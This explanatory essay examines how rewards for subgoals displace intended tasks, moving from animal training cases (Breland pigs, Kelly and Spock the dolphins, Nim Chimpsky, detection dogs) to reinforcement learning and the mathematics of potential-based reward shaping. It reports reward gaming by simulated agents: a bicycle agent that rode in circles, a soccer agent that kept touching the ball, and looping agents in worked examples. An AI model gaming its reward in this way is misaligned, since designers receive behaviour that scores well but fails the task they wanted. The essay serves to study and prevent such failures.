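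In most of these experiments the pellet arrives whatever the animal does, so a sign-tracker loses nothing by nibbling the lever. The link between sign-tracking and misbehaviour that loses the animal food is therefore an inference. The 2014 pigeon model makes this inference explicit by treating the one successful pigeon as a goal-tracker and the rest as sign-trackers. That reading is reasonable, but the model needs a separate set of parameter values for the successful pigeon, which made it likely to fit that bird. Nobody tested whether the Brelands' failing chickens were sign-trackers.

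### A model of the competition

In *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) put the explanation in reinforcement learning terms. In their model, a learned preference for whatever earns reward and a built-in tendency to approach signs of reward compete for control of each action.

They start with the omission experiment. On every trial the pigeon either pecks (G, for "go") or withholds the peck (N, for "no-go"). Withholding earns a reward of 1 and pecking earns 0. The bird keeps three running estimates:

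- $q_N$, the reward it expects from withholding
- $q_G$, the reward it expects from pecking
- $v$, the average reward per trial, whatever it does

Each estimate starts at zero. After a trial, the bird moves $v$ part of the way towards the reward $r$ that it has just received:

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,(r - v)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the value moves with each update. The bird updates $q_N$ in the same way after trials on which it withheld, and $q_G$ after trials on which it pecked. With enough experience, $q_N$ approaches 1 and $q_G$ approaches 0, so the bird knows that withholding is rewarded and pecking is not.

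If the bird chose by these estimates alone, its probability of withholding would be

$$p(N) = \sigma\big(\mu\,(q_N - q_G)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number $x$ into a probability, which is one half when $x$ is zero and approaches 1 as $x$ grows. The parameter $\mu$ sets how strongly the bird favours the better action. With $\mu = 5$, a fully trained bird would withhold on more than 99% of trials.

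Dayan and colleagues then add the built-in tendency. They assume that the expectation of food pushes the bird towards pecking, with a force equal to $v$. A weight $\omega$ (omega), between 0 and 1, sets how much this push counts against the learned preference:

$$p(N) = \sigma\Big(\mu\,\big[(1-\omega)(q_N - q_G) - \omega v\big]\Big)$$

When $\omega$ is 0, the equation is the same as before. A standard reinforcement-learning program works this way because only reward favours one action over another. In a language model, though, habits from earlier training might have an effect similar to that of a nonzero $\omega$.

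If a fully trained bird with $\mu = 5$ and a strong built-in tendency to peck, $\omega = 0.8$, has been withholding on 80% of trials, then $v$ is 0.8. The term in square brackets is $0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 0.8 = -0.44$. Multiplying by 5 gives −2.2, and the probability of withholding drops to about 10%. The bird's earlier success has made the key such a strong predictor of reward that the bird now pecks about 90% of the time.

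The bird then loses most of its food, and $v$ falls. When $v$ has fallen to 0.1, the brackets contain $0.2 - 0.08 = 0.12$, and the probability of withholding is back up to about 65%. Between these extremes is a balance at which the bird withholds just often enough to keep $v$ steady. For $\omega = 0.8$, it withholds on about 38% of trials at this balance, so it loses more than 60% of its food. For $\omega = 0.2$, it withholds on about 95%.

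The pull weakens as the food disappears, which explains why the pigeons neither gave up pecking nor pecked every time. It also means that a bigger reward may not help. Doubling the reward doubles both $q_N$ and $v$, which has the same effect in the equation as doubling $\mu$. The bird then almost always withholds with $\omega = 0.2$, but with $\omega = 0.8$ withholding falls from 38% to about 34%. The dividing line is at $\omega = 2/3$, where the bird withholds half the time whatever the size of the reward.

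If hunger makes food more valuable, and if the pull towards the coin was strong, the Brelands' trainers may have made the problem worse by working with hungry pigs. Dayan and colleagues are more cautious, noting that researchers disagree about how directly hunger affects the Pavlovian side of the competition.

A second example in the paper uses an 8-by-12 grid maze with food just inside a fence and, elsewhere, a light that the simulated animal has previously encountered together with food. When $\omega$ is low, the animal goes to the food. As $\omega$ rises, the light diverts it from more and more starting points, until it visits the light first from almost anywhere. The learned side of the model encodes the best route throughout these runs, so the detours are not caused by a fault in it.

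The equation does not explain why the Brelands' pigs worked well for weeks or months before they slowed down. A simulated bird with a strong pull starts at even odds and only gets worse. Dayan and colleagues suggest that early in training, an animal plans by thinking ahead to what an action will bring, so it can see that rooting the coin delays its food. With practice, on their hypothesis, it switches to habit, which works from stored values without looking ahead, and the built-in tendency overrides habit more easily than it overrides planning. They proposed testing this by damaging the brain areas that support one kind of control or the other, but in the 2006 paper it remains an untested prediction.

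The modellers also chose the value of the weight $\omega$. They expected it to be fairly high, since approaching signs of food has usually served animals well over evolutionary time, and thought it might fall as an animal gathers evidence that approach is failing. The pigs had months of such evidence, yet they got slower. So either $\omega$ hardly changes in such cases or something else, such as the switch to habit, outweighs its fall.

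Burgos's neural networks show that the explanation doesn't depend on having two kinds of learning, since they used a single learning rule throughout. The network that misbehaved the most represented food, and he had wired its Pavlovian output to inhibit the trained response. The result shows that such wiring is enough to produce misbehaviour, but because he built it in, the result isn't evidence that animals' brains have it.

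### When a rewarded step becomes a trap

The experiments suggest that a trainer should worry about a step when it puts the animal in contact with an object that reliably comes before food, the species has a feeding behavior that suits the object, and that behavior prevents the next step. All three conditions held for the raccoon and its coin.

If the last condition is missing, the built-in tendency can help. Pigeons learn to peck a lit key faster by autoshaping than when the trainer rewards only pecks, because the signal already draws the response that the trainer wants. In the maze, a light close to the food would lead the animal to it. The tendency probably also helped the Brelands train chickens to peck their first capsules, which were stationary, since a chicken is inclined to peck at a small object near food.

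The account also implies which remedies should work. Extra food may not help, and nor may a stricter rule about what earns it, since a pigeon under omission training already faces the strictest rule possible. Changing the object or keeping it out of reach should work better. Experimenters have long done this, usually without making much of it. In 1937, more than twenty years before the Brelands published, Skinner had a rat called Pliny that was trained to drop a marble down a hole. Pliny kept mouthing the marble and pulling it back out as it disappeared, so Skinner built a chimney around the hole. According to Timberlake, intrusions of this kind are "more the rule than the exception" when a researcher tries to train a new behaviour, and researchers usually respond by adjusting the equipment until they stop. When Timberlake built his own levers for rats, the animals chewed, tugged and shook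 them. If laboratories routinely adjust their equipment to prevent such behaviour, their published results will make it look rarer than it is.

Predicting a particular case is harder. Under the contact rule, the grasshopper mouse touched the ball bearing less often than the deer mouse did. A trainer who knew only what each species eats would have expected the grasshopper mouse to show the most interest in the ball, because it is the keenest hunter of the seven. Timberlake and Washburne suggested afterwards that a skilled hunter may be quicker to notice that a steel ball rolls too regularly to be prey and can't be eaten.

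## Animals paid for each piece of the task

The Brelands' pigs lost food by rooting their coins, and the pigeons under omission training lost food by pecking. Other animals have repeated a step because the trainer rewarded every repetition. The best-known example is a dolphin that traded litter for fish, but the evidence for it is weak. Research on scent-detection dogs is much stronger, though its results are less clear-cut than the dolphin story.

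### Dolphins that traded litter for fish

Kelly, a bottlenose dolphin, lived at Marine Life Oceanarium in Gulfport, Mississippi. Visitors dropped things into the pool, so the trainers taught the dolphins to trade whatever they found for fish. In The Sun Magazine's version, Kelly hid paper under a weight at the bottom of the pool, tore off a piece whenever a trainer passed, and got a fish for each piece.

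The story was in print by 2003, but the earliest first-hand account seems to be an interview with Tim Hoffland. He became Marine Life's director of training in 1991 and worked with Kelly for 15 years. In *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin* (2018), Eveleth quotes his recollection that Kelly often swam straight to the bottom, "Like she knew exactly where they were", while the other dolphins searched. When the staff drained the pool to replace some glass, they found a pile of garbage under the rocks. Eveleth adds that litter of any size earned the same amount of fish and that Kelly brought the trainers small pieces.

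Hoffland is a witness to the hoard, but none of his quoted remarks mention tearing, so later tellers may have added that detail. He was also speaking more than ten years after he last saw Kelly, and nobody seems to have counted the pieces or the fish, so the story remains an anecdote.

An older case offers better evidence of tearing because someone watched the dolphin do it. In the summer of 1978, the trainer Jim Mullen was giving the dolphins at Marine World in Redwood City, California, a fish for each piece of litter. A dolphin called Spock kept bringing him brown paper, so Mullen sent an assistant to watch through the pool windows. The assistant saw Spock tear pieces from a paper bag lodged behind an inlet pipe. Once, when the whole bag came loose, Spock pushed it back, tore off a small piece and delivered that. The account is still Mullen's recollection, which Futility Closet's *Tursiops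 Economicus* (2022) reprints from a 2011 book by the psychologist Diana Reiss.

A dolphin that tears a bag into ten scraps can earn ten fish instead of one. Hoarding also earns fish, because a dolphin that finds litter when no trainer is around can store it and trade it later. Both habits leave litter in the water for longer, and the trainers wanted a clean pool, so the rewarded subgoal displaces the intended task. The displacement was fairly mild in Spock's case, since the whole bag would have come out eventually, though in exchange for many fish.

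Neither account describes a change in the rewards. Mullen could have given fish in proportion to the size of each piece of litter, so that ten scraps earned no more than the bag they came from. The dolphins would then have gained nothing by tearing litter up, but they could still have gained by hoarding it. Rewarding them only for a clean pool at the end of the day would have removed both incentives, but the dolphins would have had trouble learning which actions had earned the fish.

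*Can Dolphins Plan their Behavior?* (Kuczaj, Xitco and Gory, 2010) describes an experiment in which two other dolphins worked with an apparatus that released one fish after a dolphin had dropped four weights into it. The dolphins had learned the task from human divers, who always carried one weight at a time. When the experimenters moved the weights far enough away, both dolphins quickly began carrying several per trip, although each worked alone and neither had seen it done. They did the opposite of what Spock did, because splitting the load under this rule meant more swimming for no extra fish.

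Kuczaj and colleagues took this as evidence of planning, but they warn that trial and error can produce behaviour that looks planned, and that only a full record of the animal's attempts can distinguish the two. Nobody kept such a record for Kelly or Spock. One scrap that tore off by accident and earned a whole fish could have been enough to start the habit. The trainer has the same problem whether or not the animal planned. Foresight might affect how soon a learner finds the loophole, and according to Eveleth, Kelly was the only dolphin in her pool to find it.

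### Nim and the signs that got results

In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace had the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky raised among people in New York to find out whether an ape that learned American Sign Language could create sentences. Nim's case is far better documented than the dolphins', because his teachers whispered what he signed into cassette recorders as they worked.

Terrace told Columbia News, in *Project Nim Revisited*, that Nim's signs earned him "food, drink, hugs and other physical rewards". A single appropriate sign was enough for a reward. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) states that nobody ever required Nim to combine signs or rewarded one order over another, though teachers may have unknowingly given him special praise for an interesting combination.

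Between the ages of about 18 and 35 months, Nim produced 19,203 recorded combinations of two or more signs, of 5,235 types. But most of his utterances were single signs, and his average utterance stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs over the last 19 months of the project, while his vocabulary grew from 42 signs to 125. Children's utterances start at a similar average length and then get longer.

Nim's longer utterances added little. His most frequent two-sign combination was "play me", and his most frequent three-sign combination was "play me Nim". His longest utterance began "give orange me give eat orange" and had 16 signs, but only five different ones, all suited to getting an orange.

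Signing a long string could have raised Nim's chance of a reward. Suppose that a teacher holding an orange is waiting for one particular sign, and that each sign Nim tries has a 30% chance of being the right one. Four different signs would then succeed about 76% of the time ($1 - 0.7^4$), for very little extra effort. These numbers are invented, and Terrace and colleagues did not report whether long utterances earned more than short ones. The low average length of Nim's utterances also suggests that he seldom needed a long string. Rewards explain the lack of growth in that average better than they explain the 16-sign string, because if signing "orange" gets the orange, adding grammar earns nothing more.

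Copying the teacher would have been an even easier way to find the right sign. Nim put a verb before "me" or "Nim" 788 times and after it only 158 times. Fixed habits about where to place each sign did not account for such patterns, which at first looked like evidence of grammar. Terrace and colleagues then transcribed three and a half hours of videotape. Of 585 utterances by Nim, 87% directly followed something the teacher had signed. Of those, 39.1% contained only signs that the teacher had just used. Such utterances made up about 34% of Nim's total, compared with 18% for children at a similar stage. Only 7.3% of Nim's utterances added something to the teacher's signs, compared with about 21% for the children, and the additions were mostly signs such as "me", "hug" and "eat" that suit almost any request.

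Terrace and colleagues concluded that an ape signs mainly because it is required to sign to get a reward, not to identify things or pass on information. Even an apology can be a way to get a reward. Earlier in the project, Terrace and Bever noted that Nim sometimes signed "hug" to get reassurance after biting too hard or touching something forbidden.

Terrace and colleagues argued that other apes were doing much the same. In one film of Washoe, a chimpanzee taught by Allen and Beatrice Gardner, all 35 of her multi-sign sequences came after a similar utterance or a prompt from the teacher. Washoe had also signed "water bird" near a swan, which her trainer Roger Fouts took as a new name for it. Terrace and colleagues pointed out that she had a long history of answering the question "what that?", and may have named the water and then the bird. They also objected to the Gardners' scoring, which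 counted "blue" as a correct answer to a question about the colour of a red ball because blue is a colour.

The Gardners and Fouts blamed the drills and constant turnover of teachers in Nim's schooling. The project's own notes partly support them. Sixty temporary volunteers taught Nim over 46 months, and not all of his teachers signed fluently. But Terrace and colleagues found no systematic difference between his signing in the classroom and at home, where lessons were less formal. Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager, who studied Nim after his return to Oklahoma, reported in 1989 that he signed more spontaneously and interrupted less in relaxed conversation than in drills. This suggests that the training produced some of the behaviour Terrace attributed to the limits of apes.

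Sue Savage-Rumbaugh replied differently, arguing that rewarding an ape for producing symbols is a poor way to teach language. Her bonobo Kanzi learned his first symbols by watching trainers teach his mother, and later responded correctly to roughly seven in ten of several hundred unfamiliar spoken requests. These results concern understanding, so they do not show that an ape can create sentences, but they weaken any general conclusion about ape language based on animals that were rewarded for signing.

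Nim's behaviour counts as displacement only if he could have learned more than he did. If chimpanzees cannot learn grammar, better rewards would not have helped. Nobody ran the comparison that would settle this, with a second chimpanzee rewarded only for utterances that told the teacher something new. Nim's teachers had no reason to try it because none of them had yet noticed how much he was copying them.

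### Detection dogs paid for the alert

A detection dog sniffs a place or a set of samples and signals a find with a trained alert, such as sitting down. The handler then gives it food or a toy. When the dog correctly passes over a clean sample, it usually gets nothing. *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, I* (Aviles-Rosa, DeChant and colleagues, 2023) describes this as common practice. This reward scheme therefore seems to encourage false alerts.

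How strongly they do so depends on the set-up. In a hypothetical session, a dog is given 100 samples one at a time. Half contain the target odour, and the dog gets one treat for each correct alert. The table shows how many treats three dogs would earn if the trainer rewarded none, 40% or all of the correct passes.

| What the dog does | No passes paid | 40% of passes paid | All passes paid |
|---|---|---|---|
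| Alerts to every sample | 50 treats | 50 treats | 50 treats |
| Never alerts | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Is always right | 50 | 70 | 100 |

If the trainer pays only for alerts, a dog that alerts to everything earns as much as a perfect one and can stop sniffing.

A line-up gives the dog more reason to be careful. In the apparatus that Aviles-Rosa and colleagues used, each trial offered three ports, and at most one held the target. When 36 of 40 trials contained a target, an accurate dog could earn 36 treats, while a dog that alerted at a random port would earn about 12. A dog that guessed wrong on a target trial missed a treat. On the four blank trials, it lost nothing by giving a false alert, because a correct "all clear" earned no treat and only led to the next trial.

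The same reasoning gives a rule for doubtful samples. Let $p$ be the probability, as far as the dog can tell, that a sample is positive. Let $r$ be the average reward for a correct alert, $a$ the average reward for a correct pass, and $c$ the cost of a false alert in lost time or lost chances. Alerting is worth $pr - (1-p)c$ and passing is worth $(1-p)a$, so alerting pays better whenever

$$p > \frac{a + c}{r + a + c}$$

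With $a$ and $c$ both at zero, any $p$ above zero justifies an alert. With $r = 1$, $a = 0.4$ and $c = 0$, the dog should alert only when $p$ is above about 29%. Under the formula, a larger $r$ lowers the threshold, so increasing the reward for correct alerts should also produce more false ones.

In *The Effect of Reinforcement Rate Variations on Hits and False Alarms*, Sargisson and McLean (2010) tested something close to that prediction with six mine-detection dogs in Angola. A pump drew air from the ground through filters. The dogs then sniffed the filters and sat down beside any that smelled of explosives. Between 94% and 99% of the filters were clean. Over 28 weeks, the trainers rewarded 20–30% of correct alerts, then 35–50%, and finally 60–75%.

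The dogs made more correct alerts at the two higher reward rates than at the lowest. False alerts did not differ significantly between the three rates, though they should have risen too if higher reward rates had only made the dogs readier to alert. In weeks when the dogs found more of the positive filters, they also tended to make fewer false alerts (a correlation of −0.72). Sargisson and McLean concluded that higher reward rates had made the dogs better at telling the filters apart.

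This is good evidence against the simple claim that rewarding alerts produces false ones, though it does not refute the arithmetic. All six dogs had the reward rates in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The dogs also had years of training behind them and occasionally got a reward for ignoring a whole set of clean filters. The trainers never rewarded a false alert. They changed how often they rewarded correct alerts, and a dog that is rewarded more often for being right has more reason to sniff carefully.

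The criterion for a correct alert may matter more than how often trainers reward it. The intervention in *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* rewarded dogs for sniffing sealed parcels more intensively and for responding to fainter odours. The dogs searched more methodically but gave more false alerts. The researchers suggest that the dogs had become willing to respond when the odour was weak or unclear, and that a short course with many targets had led them to expect one. They recommend further training in ignoring ambiguous odours. Their explanation fits the formula, since a dog that has met many targets will start from a higher $p$, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

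Rewarding only finds can also make a dog stop looking. Aviles-Rosa and colleagues trained 18 dogs in two rooms where 90% of trials contained smokeless powder, then cut the figure to 10% in one room. All 18 dogs got worse in that room, mainly because they no longer searched properly, but they continued to do well in the other. Their performance recovered when the targets became frequent again. The proposed explanation is that the target odour works like a trainer's click, rewarding the search that led to it, so in a room with few targets the search goes unrewarded. Explosives are rare in real searches, and a dog that has stopped searching will miss them.

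Trainers have several ways to encourage dogs not to alert when there is no target. The medical detection dogs in *A Lesson in Standardization* got a reward for searching a blank run without alerting. For *Discrimination of SARS-CoV-2 infected patient samples by detection dogs*, the trainers included wheels with no target sample so that the dogs would not assume that one port always held the target. Without blank wheels, a dog that finds nothing still does best by alerting at the most likely port.

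Rewarding passes carries its own risk, as the bottom two rows of the table show. If every correct pass earns a treat, a dog that never alerts collects 50 treats for no work. In *A canine model to evaluate the effect of exercise intensity and duration*, the trainers always rewarded correct alerts but gradually reduced the share of correct passes they rewarded to 40%, to keep the dogs finding the target. By the end of training, the dogs gave false alerts at a rate of 5% and missed 2% of targets. Those error rates are low, but no group was trained on another schedule for comparison, so it's unclear how much the rewards contributed.

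*Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* warns that a handler may unintentionally cue a dog to alert, much as Nim's teachers prompted his signs. A dog that follows these cues can earn its treats in training without relying on its nose, so many of these experiments keep the handler from knowing where the target is.

### When the error earns part of the reward

A trainer can also reward a mistake by letting the animal correct it. If a dog alerts at the wrong port, moves to the right one and gets a treat, the treat follows the whole sequence, so the dog may learn the error as the first step in a chain.

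Some training procedures let a dog keep guessing until it earns a reward. The dogs in *A Lesson in Standardization* got no reward for an incorrect alert, but the trainers encouraged them to keep searching, and the next correct alert earned a click and food. In *Development of an automated human scent olfactometer*, the computer recorded only a dog's first response, but during training the dog could keep searching after an error until it found the target. With three ports and one target, a dog that tries the ports in random order under this rule always finds the target, after two attempts on average. It gets as many treats as an accurate dog and loses only a little time. If the first error ends the trial, as in *An Automated Canine Line-Up for Detection Dog Research*, the same guessing succeeds only a third of the time.

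The evidence that such chains form comes from a simpler task. In 1963 Charles Catania and David Cutts gave people two buttons, only one of which ever produced rewards, at irregular intervals. Many people kept pressing the useless button too, because a rewarded press on the other often followed soon after. When the experimenters added a delay so that a press on the working button could not be rewarded soon after a press on the useless one, people pressed the useless button less. Since nothing about the useless button had changed, the decline is fairly direct evidence that the rewards following soon after had kept the habit going.

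It is less clear how often this happens to detection dogs. A dog that gets its treat sooner by going straight to the target has some reason to drop the error, and letting it keep searching after an error maintains its motivation while it is learning. One alternative is errorless learning, in which the trainer starts with wrong answers that are easy to reject, such as empty containers, and gradually makes them more like the target. *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century*, a 2021 review, noted that nobody had yet compared how errorless learning and trial and error affect detection dogs' ability to find targets and ignore everything else.

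## The bicycle that rode in circles

In 1978, Spock the dolphin earned a fish for every scrap of a paper bag he delivered and lost nothing by leaving the rest in the pool. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training a program whose first rewards had a similar gap.

The program had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. At each time step it chose how to turn the handlebars and shift the rider's weight. It had to learn balancing and navigation together, and acting at random at first, it would almost never reach the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore used shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology.

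Their learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), stores estimates called Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the return that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on with its current policy. Suppose the agent takes action $a$, receives reward $r$, arrives in state $s'$ and chooses its next action $a'$. In the simplest version, it then corrects the old estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

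Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The λ (lambda) in the name, a number between 0 and 1, controls how far each correction spreads back over the preceding steps. When the bicycle falls, the agent lowers its estimates for the final move and the few before it.

In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They noted that this behaviour was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

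That remark shows that circling earned some reward, but not that it earned more than riding to the goal. Suppose the reward is proportional to the distance gained towards the goal, with no penalty for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle rides about 188 metres per lap, getting 60 metres closer to the goal on one half and 60 metres farther away on the other. It therefore earns reward for about a third of the distance it rides, while a bicycle heading straight for the goal earns reward for every metre.

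Riding straight to the goal earns more at first, but that ride ends after a kilometre. A circling bicycle earns as much from progress after about 3.1 kilometres and can then keep earning. If the rides had a time limit, a big enough bonus for arrival would make the straight ride worth more. Steep discounting would do the same, because the agent would give little weight to rewards that far ahead.

The rewarded subgoal therefore probably displaced the intended task here, but the quoted account isn't enough to be sure. The agent could also have circled because a steady turn may be easier for a beginner to hold than a straight line. If its straight rides kept ending in falls, circling would have been the best it could do at that stage.

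Randløv and Alstrøm eventually trained an agent to balance and reach the goal, using one network for balance and another for steering. About twenty years later, other researchers used newer algorithms without shaping to train a single agent to steer a simulated bicycle to a target.

A simulated soccer player built by David Andre and Astro Teller had a similar problem. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports that the player was rewarded for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. It learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible. The paper's brief description gives no reward values, so we can't compare what the player earned with what it could have earned by playing properly. But a player beside the ball can earn the touch reward again almost immediately, while chances to score are rare in a real match.

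### Paying for position instead of movement

Ng and colleagues asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. They used the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving between states under each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The designer adds a shaping reward $F$ to the original reward $R$, and the agent trains on the sum.

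Klassen shows how this can go wrong with the example of a bicycle on a line of four positions, with the goal just past the last one. Each ordinary move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. The designer then adds 3 points for each move to the right. A step to the right now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip between two neighbouring positions gains 1 point. Because another round trip always raises the total, going back and forth forever scores higher than finishing.

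Ng and colleagues' solution is to give each state a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$, and to pay the agent for the change in potential:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential is like height in a landscape. The agent earns points by climbing and loses them by coming back down. If Klassen's four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step to the right still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. A round trip therefore loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added any extra rewards.

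The payments cancel along any path. Over three steps, with each later step discounted by another factor of $\gamma$, the shaping rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first bracket contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second removes it. The same happens to $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, which leaves only the two ends of the path. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the general case. If a path of $N$ steps has an ordinary return of $U$, its return with shaping is

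$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't change $\Phi(s_0)$, because it is the potential of the starting state. On an endless path, the other term goes to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping then changes the return of every path from a given start by the same amount, so the potential-based form is sufficient to ensure that the best path stays the same.

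The same holds for each decision. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, the shaped version is $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in that state, so subtracting it doesn't change how the actions rank. Klassen adds that this identity holds for any policy. A policy that falls one point short of the best in training also falls one point short on the original task. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum in practice.

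If the bicycle's potential were minus its distance from the goal, then on each lap it would lose nearly all the reward it had gained by riding toward the goal as it rode away again. The soccer player's potential could be 1 while it touched the ball and 0 otherwise. It would then gain $\gamma$ for touching the ball and lose 1 if it stopped touching it on the next step. Discounted by one step, that loss is also $\gamma$, so the two cancel.

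### Five steps from the goal

An invented example shows the size of the effect. An agent starts 5 steps from a goal that pays 10 on arrival, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The designer adds 1 point for each step closer but charges nothing for a step back. Going straight to the goal is then worth

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4 + 10\gamma^4 \approx 14.5$$

An agent that steps forward and back forever earns a point on every second step, which is worth

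$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 50$$

The designer could make finishing the better choice by raising the reward for arrival, but it would have to exceed about 47 points.

Now let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. The first step forward takes the agent from a potential of −5 to −4 and gives a reward of $0.99 \times (-4) + 5 = 1.04$. The step back gives $0.99 \times (-5) + 4 = -0.95$. The table compares the returns from four behaviors.

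| What the agent does | No shaping | Progress paid, retreat free | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Makes ten round trips, then finishes | 7.9 | 21.0 | 12.9 |
| Steps forward and back forever | 0 | 50.3 | 5.0 |
| Stands still forever | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Every figure in the last column is 5 points higher than the figure without shaping, because $-\Phi(s_0)$ is 5. The endless loop therefore earns a small positive return, but this gives it no advantage, because the agent gets the same 5 points by standing still or by finishing. Every round trip before finishing also still delays the 10 points at the goal. Wiewiora (2003) states in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from potential-based shaping. That statement needs some care with discounting and negative potentials,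 since each round trip here earns about 0.1.

Designers sometimes leave out the $\gamma$ and reward the agent with the plain change in potential, which here subtracts a full point for each step back. The endless loop is then worth about 0.5, because the agent gains each point one step before it loses it, and finishing is worth 14.5. Finishing is still the better policy, but the proof no longer covers this reward. In a task where two policies were nearly equal, this small error could change which one was better.

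### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that if a shaping reward doesn't have the potential-based form, there is some task in which adding it means the task's best policy no longer earns the most reward. They note that any such addition may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the MDP.

Suppose an agent can go from state A to an end state either directly or through B, with no discounting. Potential-based shaping must add the same total reward on both routes, because that total depends only on the start and end states. A shaping reward that instead adds 1 point on the direct route and 3 through B can make the worse route score higher in some tasks. For example, if the original reward is 10 for the direct route and 9 through B, the direct route is better, but shaping brings its total to 11 and the detour's to 12.

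Other kinds of shaping reward can still be harmless in some tasks. A checkpoint that gives its reward only once isn't generally potential-based, yet in many tasks finishing remains the best policy. It would cause trouble if it lay far from the direct route and its reward exceeded what the agent lost by the detour. A designer who knows the task well can rule that out, but a guarantee that holds for every task is much more useful to one who doesn't know which states the agent will reach or what loops it will find there.

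The necessity result explains why the bicycle's designers could not have fixed the problem just by making the progress reward smaller. Halving it would have halved the net reward from a lap, but without discounting, any positive net reward makes another lap worthwhile.

### Tests on small grids

Ng and colleagues used two simple worlds, which Klassen's slides describe, to test whether shaping that is guaranteed not to harm the best policy also helps.

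The first was a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each move cost 1 point. When the agent tried to move in a direction, it succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. An attempt to approach the goal therefore gains roughly 0.8 squares on average, which suggests a potential of

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{\text{squares from } s \text{ to the goal}}{0.8}$$

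On a 10-by-10 grid, for example, the start is 18 squares from the goal, counting along rows and columns, and the agent loses an estimated 22.5 points on the trip. Ng and colleagues also tried a potential half as large, which badly underestimates this loss. Agents with either potential learned faster than an agent without shaping.

The potential was chosen to match $V^*(s)$, the return from state $s$ under the best policy. If the match were exact, the best action in every state would have an average immediate reward of zero, and every worse action would have a negative one. An agent that considered only its next reward would then behave perfectly. A designer who knew $V^*$ would have already solved the task, so in practice the potential is a rough guess at it.

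The second test is closer to ordinary subgoal rewards. The agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Ng and colleagues used the potential

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of flags collected so far and $t$ is an estimate of the number of steps the task takes. If $t$ is 20, the potential starts at −18 and rises to −14, −10, −6 and −2 as the agent picks up the flags, so each flag pays 4 points. The 0.5 amounts to a guess that the agent is halfway to its next target. They also tested a more finely tuned estimate, and both versions sped up learning.

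The agent could not collect the same flag twice, because the state recorded which flags it already had. Without that record, the potential could not depend on $n$, and the designer would have to reward the agent for visiting a square. The agent would lose a potential-based reward as soon as it left the square, but it could collect a simple bonus repeatedly by stepping off and on again.

These were small problems in which the designers could work out a good potential by hand. The tests are good evidence that potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but they provide little information about how to find a potential for riding a bicycle or playing soccer.

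### What happens when an episode ends

The cancellation leaves a term for the last state, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, which can change the agent's preferences when episodes end. Grześ gives an example with two possible final states, one that earns no reward and has a potential of 1,000, and another that earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent starts from a state with a potential of 0, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it gets 990 points for entering the first state and about 110 for entering the second. The shaping therefore makes it prefer the state that earns no reward. The same happens for any $\gamma$ above about 0.1.

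Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last move. He found that this only shifts the problem back a step, since the states just before the end can also have unequal potentials. Treating the potential as zero in whatever state an episode stops solves the problem. The last move then cancels everything the agent has gained or lost from shaping, apart from the constant $-\Phi(s_0)$.

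The rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode. Suppose the agent in the five-step example has only 20 steps and the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero. An agent that spends the whole time at its starting point gets a shaping total of about 0.9, while one that waits a single step from the goal gets about 4.2. Neither has finished, and both would score zero without shaping. With the final potential set to zero, both agents get 5. Partial credit for getting close can compete with the task, which potential-based shaping was supposed to prevent, even though a designer might like to give it.

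Correct shaping therefore adds the same total reward to successful and failed episodes. It helps only by changing when rewards arrive, so the agent can tell good moves from bad ones before the episode ends. A learning method that used only the total for each attempt would gain nothing from it. This also matters when designers use the same cancelling form to score a language model's reasoning steps.

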